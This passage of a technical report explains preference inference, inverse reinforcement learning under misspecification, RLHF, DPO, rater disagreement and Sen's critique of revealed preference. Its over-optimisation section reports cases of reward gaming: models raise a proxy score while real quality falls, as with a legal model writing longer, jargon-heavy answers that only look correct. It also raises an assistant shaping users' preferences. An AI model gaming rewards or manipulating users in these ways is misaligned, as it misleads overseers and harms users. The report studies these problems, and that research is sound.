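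Their framework shows exactly where two economists disagree, but it leaves them to decide which choices count. Like GARP, it misses a mistake that someone makes every time. If someone always buys the more expensive of two identical medicines because she thinks it is stronger, $P^*$ ranks it higher. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a reply to Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky, objects on similar grounds. It argues that most policies based on behavioural research deal with inattention, inertia or unrealistic optimism, which can defeat people's own ends, and that an analyst may have data showing that they do. Bernheim's answer to the general idea of looking behind choices is that inferring or measuring well-being has serious conceptual difficulties of its own. The objection to the framework still seems right for the medicines, at least, because a chemist can show that they are identical without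 any theory of well-being.

### Evidence about what people believe

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Bernheim and Rangel cite them for the view that choices alone can't identify preferences. The two claims are compatible if the analyst adds an assumption about what people care about.

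A bet is one way to do this. Suppose that every evening the woman bets at even odds that she will run the next morning, and every morning she loses. If she cares only about the money, she must think she has at least an even chance of running, which is evidence that her evening plan depends on a false belief. But she may have bet to give herself a reason to get up, in which case the bet is evidence that she wants to run. And if she correctly predicts that she will switch the alarm off, and sets it anyway, bets can't show whether switching it off is a mistake.

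How someone reaches a decision can also be evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has to call Bob's bet or fold. She might call because she wants to win and judges from her cards that she probably will, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted to win. To see this in a human brain, though, we would first have to work out which activity represented the cards. In practice we would watch her play when she knew Bob's hand, but interpreting that also requires assumptions about how rational she is.

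### How much does a wrong model of error matter?

An analyst who accepts an approximate model of human error needs to know how accurate it must be. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the analyst is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

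The commuter from the previous section, whose discount factor is 0.9, shows why. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.91. He can then shape the reward with any numbers $h$ without changing how well it fits, including $h(\text{Work})=-1000$ and $h(\text{Home})=0$. But shaping only cancels at the discount factor used to build it. At 0.9 it leaves behind

$$(0.91-0.90)\times(-1000) = -10$$

for every step that ends at Work. This swamps her true reward of 1 for staying there, so a machine that optimised the learned reward with her own discount factor would keep her at Home.

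Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the reward. The simplest case is someone who is almost indifferent between two roads. If she chooses one road 50.1% of the time and the analyst records 49.9%, he gets her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong preferences are, but sending her down the wrong road would make her only very slightly worse off. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had shown that a wrong noise scale doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

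Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find a bad worst case, in which a person's behaviour is very close to the assumed model but the inferred reward is far off. To construct it, they change her behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice. They then prove a bound that holds under two assumptions. The data must single out one reward, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding can't make someone who prefers it switch to vanilla. Then

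$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the assumed model $\tilde\pi$ predicts the person's real policy $\pi^*$, and here $c$ measures how sharply the log probabilities curve. A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper bound on the error. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, so a small mistake can cause only a small error in the inferred parameters.

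The two papers seem to contradict each other because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's result depends on. We can do the same for the commuter by anchoring the rewards for staying at Home and returning Home at 0, their true values. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 then infers rewards of −1.02 for the trip to Work and 0.98 for staying there. The true values are −1 and 1, so the wrong discount factor causes almost no error. Skalse and Abate object that data from real problems rarely single out one reward, but they accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, provided the true reward isn't excluded.

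The guarantee can also be very loose. For the commuter, Hong and colleagues' formula limits the divergence between the two policies to at most 4.4, but the actual divergence is less than 0.0001.

Their experiments are better evidence that ordinary mistakes are manageable. In small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby state worth 1 or take a riskier route past lava to a goal worth more. Some of these people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The analyst assumed neither bias and had to infer the goal's value. The error in the inferred value was small whenever the assumed model was close to how the person behaved.

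Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The analyst had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate the players. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this human policy. But the intermediate models were mixtures of near-perfect play and the human policy, so each was closer to the truth by construction. Researchers who try to improve a model of human behaviour can't be sure that each change brings it closer to the truth. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer.

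### Learning the biases

If the analyst knows what kind of mistake someone makes, the mistake may do little harm to inference about what she wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared inference under the correct model with inference under the usual assumption of noisy rationality. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases did. For example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead may take a nearby reward because she doesn't see a much larger one further away. An analyst who assumes she saw both will conclude that the distant one isn't much better.

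Owain Evans and colleagues (2016) inferred biases and preferences together. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to identify short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present. This approach requires a list of possible biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid needing such a list by learning biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks, but concluded, according to Hong and colleagues, that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains part of the difficulty. If the method has to learn the planner from behaviour alone, more tasks can't rule out the degenerate planners.

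Later methods make more specific assumptions about how people plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Their method can therefore infer a goal from a plan that fails, as when someone sets out for a locked door without the key. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds a model of what people pay attention to.

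*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who rate language models' answers. Earlier methods gave less weight to all ratings collected in situations that tend to cause bias, including ratings from people who weren't biased. The newer method instead adjusts the rater's assumed rationality for each rating. It still needs a way to recognise which ratings are biased.

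### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A person who has just subscribed to a film service may watch comedies for a month before discovering that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about her preferences from the choices she makes while still learning, without seeing how much she enjoyed each film.

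They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who always predicts that her last choice was the best one does almost as well as she does, with a total loss at most 1 higher than hers if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But he can't learn anything else with certainty. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or like everything equally, and has no regret in either case.

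The observer can learn more if her choices follow the logit rule and her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. Suppose she prefers thrillers to comedies by one unit of the noise scale, so she will eventually choose thrillers 73% of the time, but for the first 100 evenings she doesn't know which she prefers and chooses each half the time. The observer estimates the difference in reward as the logarithm of the ratio of thrillers to comedies in her whole history. His estimate is 0.89 after 1,000 evenings and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this method, including for sequences of decisions. They point out that the logit rule is a doubtful model of human limitations, because someone who follows it exactly must know the exact value of every option.

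Some people never learn, because their expectations affect how they interpret what happens. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses between options and treats some failures as successes. If she does this with a fixed probability, an observer who sees only her choices cannot detect it. For example, if a restaurant serves good meals 60% of the time and she remembers half of the bad ones as good, she behaves exactly like someone who remembers every meal accurately at a restaurant where 80% of the meals are good.

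A diner with confirmation bias becomes more likely to dismiss a bad meal as she grows more confident in the restaurant. Biechy and colleagues prove that she may keep going to a worse restaurant forever. They don't know whether an observer could detect the bias from her choices alone, but they show that he could by intervening. If he arranges a long enough run of bad meals, an accurate diner will leave, but a biased one who is confident enough will stay.

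The test works because the model specifies what a failure is. A real diner might also stay because she likes the owner, which isn't a mistake. To rule this out, the observer would have to know that she goes there only for the food.

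## How do comparisons between answers become a language model's objective?

Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody has written down a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such choices into a score, then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method began as a way to solve problems whose goals are hard to specify. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. Other researchers then applied the method to writing summaries and following instructions, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous.

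Comparison data fall somewhere between revealed and stated preferences, because a rater chooses between two answers but usually has no use for either.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model is a policy in the sense used so far. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example answers, which gives a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This model generates two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair.

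The developer then assumes that each answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that people choose by the logit rule. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = F\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad F(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A whole answer counts as one choice, so there is no planning to work backwards through, as there was with Zurcher's buses. The reward model that estimates the scores is usually a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to reduce the average of

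$$-\ln F\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 0, which implies that people choose the first 73% of the time. If the rater chose the first, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If she chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and the push in the other direction is almost three times as strong.

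In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to maximise

$$E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = E\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Both averages are over answers that the model being trained writes. (Most papers call the weight $\beta$, but this report uses $\beta$ for the discount factor.) The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model favours answers that the starting model would rarely have written. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may end up writing only a few high-scoring answers.

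Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a joke 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With $\lambda=1$, the best policy tells the joke 45% of the time. With $\lambda=0.5$ it does so 86% of the time, and with no penalty it always does.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found that a developer can skip the reward model. Their derivation starts from the policy that maximises the penalised objective, which is the logit rule with the starting model's probabilities in front. (The calculation that gave the logit rule from maximum entropy gives this too.)

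$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\ln Z(x)$$

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

$$\text{loss} = -\ln F\big(\lambda\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

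The second line solves the first for the reward, the third subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the fourth puts that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss. In this loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the log probability $\pi_\theta$ gives answer $y$ minus the log probability the starting model gives $y$.

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, but this also means it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the joke example with $\lambda=1$, $\ln Z$ is 0.49, and the log ratio is −0.49 for the plain answer and 1.51 for the joke. Adding $\ln Z$ to each gives the scores of 0 and 2, but the difference is 2 either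 way.

The cancellation also means that comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, just as the commuter's choices did for each state. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't change the best policy. But it would matter to someone using the scores to find prompts that a model answers badly, because an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

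Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning because the language model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so it has the same problems when people disagree.

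### Practice in 2026

RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training. Lambert divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result, as with a maths answer or code. He associates preference training mainly with style and qualities that are hard to quantify. He also thinks preference data are hard to replace, because nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from a model's answers.

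DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has nevertheless moved away from the usual reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on that model family, the company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output only a number with the language model itself, which uses rubrics to reason about answers and evaluate them. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations and calls the scoring highly robust. However, a model that judges answers like its own may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

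DeepSeek also now trains specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, instead of training one model on all its rewards at once. It then trains a single student model, on text the student writes, to match the word probabilities of more than ten of these specialists. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same kind of distillation, according to Lambert's Interconnects post *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*. So the objective of a 2026 model can combine test results, written criteria, a model's judgements and some human comparisons, none of which has to appear directly in the last stage of training.

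### When raters disagree

Suppose five people compare three answers, A, B and C. Three people rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | A | B | C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest average win rate. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. A language model trained on these scores would favour B. The scores also imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

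*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. With unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, the learned scores rank answers by average win rate, as does the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. (The theorem adds a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists.) At the best fit without the penalty, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer must equal the observed one, much as predicted feature totals had to equal observed totals in maximum entropy IRL. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

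The result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Without C, A would come first. A would also come first if raters saw A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Raters can also exploit the rule. If two of the three people who like A best falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.5 and A would come first.

The reward model in this example is trained on the prompt, the answers and the choices, but not on who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". Besides the rater's identity, hidden context can include the day of the week, a passing mistake or the instructions the rater was following.

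The main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 50. Including it raises average utility by 9.2 units, but users choose the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the learned score for including it is lower by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained only 1 unit.

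The rate of disagreement showed how strongly one noisy chooser preferred an option, but in data pooled from many people it may show only how many prefer each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such pooled comparisons, however many there are. Recovery is possible in some cases, such as when the hidden influences are random and affect every answer in the same way.

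They also tested the problem on a dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

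Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters seem to be using different standards. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the 25% figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These figures describe the reward models' preferences, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

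### Would a richer reward model help?

A reward model can give two answers different scores only if it represents them differently. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask what happens to disagreement as a reward model distinguishes between more answers. They write the reward as $r(x,y)=g(\phi(x,y))$, where the representation $\phi$ turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers, and the score head $g$ turns that list into one score.

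Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No score can reproduce this Condorcet cycle, because the differences $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$ would each have to be $\ln 2$, and the three always add up to zero.

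Let $\bar p$ be the pooled share of people who prefer one answer to another, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that look the same under $\phi$. Dong and colleagues compare a reward model's loss with the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every $\bar p$. They show that the excess is exactly

$$\underbrace{E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\Vert\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi\,\Vert\,F(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

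where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the model can see but no single score can fit.

In the example, suppose $\phi$ can't distinguish A from C. People prefer A to B two thirds of the time and C to B one third of the time, which averages to a half. Equal scores then fit the data as well as any prediction based on $\phi$ can, so the whole excess, 0.057 per comparison of two different answers, is embedding loss. If $\phi$ distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss is zero. The best scores are still equal, so the excess is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

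The main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss:

$$2e + \tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P, \qquad \ell_\delta=\ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

Here $e$ is the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$. $\bar P$ is the probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided pair. As the representation becomes more detailed, $e$ can only fall, while a lower bound on $\bar P$ can only rise. In experiments with people's preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation gained dimensions, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

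Dong and colleagues conclude that the most detailed representation can be worse than a coarser one. This can't be because of disagreement alone. If a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of the old one, the score head is free to ignore the new ones, so the best achievable loss can't go up. A minimum in the middle must have some further cause, such as too little data, imperfect fitting or a limit on the scores that the head may give. (The theorem does impose such a limit.)

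We can be more confident that a bigger reward model won't make disagreement go away. Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO. They also consider repeated rounds in which a developer fits the reward, shifts the answers towards higher scores and fits again. Neither kind of loss is guaranteed to shrink, and the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same score. To fit the three people in the example, a developer would have to specify whose preference the model is predicting, or keep more than one score.

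### Over-optimisation

Even if everyone agreed, the learned score would contain errors, and training favours answers with high scores whether or not those scores are right. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

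Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. They checked the optimised answers with the gold model.

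Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

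Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one and did not over-optimise more. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty helped no more than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

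Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the score is then real, so quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls. For quality to fall, the errors must be related to what the optimiser selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the opposite case, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Optimising it does no harm, even though every score is wrong. According to theoretical work cited in the paper, quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

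DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

Recent measurements show the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions earned its reward by meeting written criteria. Its score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the score it was optimising kept rising to 72%.

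*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy dropped almost immediately during training, from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. On a larger test comparing the model before and after training, 141 of 320 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. These changes made them look more like a lawyer's work, and that resemblance is easier to reward than correctness.

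How far a developer can safely optimise should depend on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

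$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because comparisons can at best identify the best of the answers compared, and the best of a large sample improves slowly as the sample grows. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above.

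They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The evidence for the square root over plain $\ln M$ is weaker. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% and did slightly better when the labels were noisy, although the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels.

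On this account, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the budget would require roughly squaring the number of comparisons, from 600 to 360,000, and would raise the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human raters, or by training a language model instead of choosing among answers it has already written.

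## Does giving people what they choose give them what they want?

A driver who takes a toll road to keep traffic away from a school can leave herself worse off. If the ten minutes she saves are worth 3 dollars to her and the toll is 4 dollars, she loses a dollar. But an economist who infers her welfare from her choice will conclude that the road is worth at least 4 dollars to her.

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to cover her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual behaviour. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his question: "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He thought a person who never needed to tell these things apart could be perfectly consistent and still be a bit of a fool.

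### Commitment

Sen's argument depends on separating self-interest, sympathy and commitment, as Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. Someone acts from sympathy when other people's suffering makes her feel worse, and from commitment when she acts on a principle whether or not it benefits her. In Sen's example, a person hears that others are being tortured. She shows sympathy if the news makes her feel ill, and commitment if she feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it.

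A person who helps out of sympathy is better off for helping, so an economist can still treat her choice as a sign of her welfare. That inference can fail when she acts out of commitment, because she may then knowingly choose what is worse for her.

In another of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. He says he would have taken the small one, and the second boy points out that he got it. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple because he enjoys seeing his friend eat the large one, he has nothing to complain about. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of politeness while wanting the large one. *Sen's Apples* interprets this kind of commitment as following a social norm to one's own disadvantage.

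An economist could reply that the polite boy must get some satisfaction from being polite, or he wouldn't do it. But this defines "satisfaction" as whatever leads to a choice, which is the circular argument that Samuelson complained about. It also doesn't explain why the boy is angry.

### The last apple

Sen's other objection is that people can have good reasons to let their choice depend on what else is on offer. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts his best-known case. A guest who would like an apple sees only one left on the table and takes nothing because other guests are around. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

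| On the table | She takes |
|---|---|
| One apple | Nothing |
| Two apples | An apple |

In the first case she chose nothing when she could have had an apple, and in the second she chose an apple when she could have had nothing. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, although she is being sensible. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't rank the two options, because she has chosen each over the other. A host who only saw her with one apple left would conclude that she doesn't like apples.

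Economists usually resolve this by describing the options more fully, so that "the last apple" and "an apple when there are others" count as different things and her choices become consistent. However, if an economist may redescribe an option whenever the menu changes, choices from different menus never involve the same options, and nothing can violate the axiom. He has to decide which features of a menu matter. In this case he relies on his knowledge of table manners, because the record of her choices shows only that they contradict each other.

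### Preferences as a thin record of values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply similar objections to training AI systems to satisfy people's preferences. They call preference a "thin" concept. Philosophers call concepts such as "good" and "bad" thin because they evaluate something but hardly describe it, while "thick" concepts such as "cruel" and "honest" do both (Li, 2026, *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*). A preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't show whether the person likes the option more, judges it better, or is just disposed to pick it.

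The missing reasons matter when circumstances change. If we know only that the guest preferred taking nothing to taking the apple, we would predict that she'd leave it even when alone, but if we know that she left it out of politeness, we can predict that she'd eat it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, such as taste or politeness. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, and finally she acts. The second stage may not produce a full ranking. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good, in which case a small improvement to one wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function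 can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are equally good. The problem also appears in experiments. In two by Cettolin and Riedl, which Li cites, about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think learned rewards are fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. They object to using a person's preferences as the target for a general assistant that works with her for years. They would instead train that assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on. It would be unsure about what she wants, and wouldn't assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. It would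 help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, put her values ahead of a passing request, and refuse to harm other people for her.

They argue that developers have already begun to use data about a standard rather than about what people enjoy. The people who compare a language model's answers are usually judging which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy.

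A defender of preferences can reasonably reply that the target should be what someone would prefer if she were better informed and had thought about it longer. This solves the case of the driver who wrongly believes that the toll road saves twenty minutes. It may also solve the case of the woman with the alarm, if reflection would lead her to side with her evening self or her morning self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but answer that some changes in what people want have nothing to do with information. People who have few options often come to want less, and people in addictive surroundings come to want more of what is there. Neither the preferences someone had before such a change nor the ones she has after it need be better informed. The easiest course for an assistant that simply served her current preferences might also be to change them.

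This answer seems right, but the proposed alternative has a similar difficulty. Someone has to say what a good assistant would do for a person whose wants have changed, and that standard will come from people's judgements, which also differ and change. Still, asking people how an assistant should behave is better than asking which answer they like. Li points out that communities would have to articulate their values, and those with less capacity for public deliberation may end up with worse standards. The case for the alternative is philosophical so far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer it as a research agenda and have not shown in an experiment that people fare better with such an assistant.

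### Two selves with one account

Choices can also be a poor guide to welfare when no principle or social norm is involved. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps before she realises it. A host who wants to please her might refill the bowl, even though she was hoping he would take it away. If she had finished the salad, refilling it would have been fine.

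Kleinberg and colleagues model an online platform as such a host. They assume that it wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from how it interprets their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another. Three features of the content determine what happens:

- Moreishness, $p$, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. If it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
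- Span, $q$, is the chance after each item that the reflective self is still interested.
- Value, $v$, is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while she is interested. Afterwards, items are worth nothing to her.

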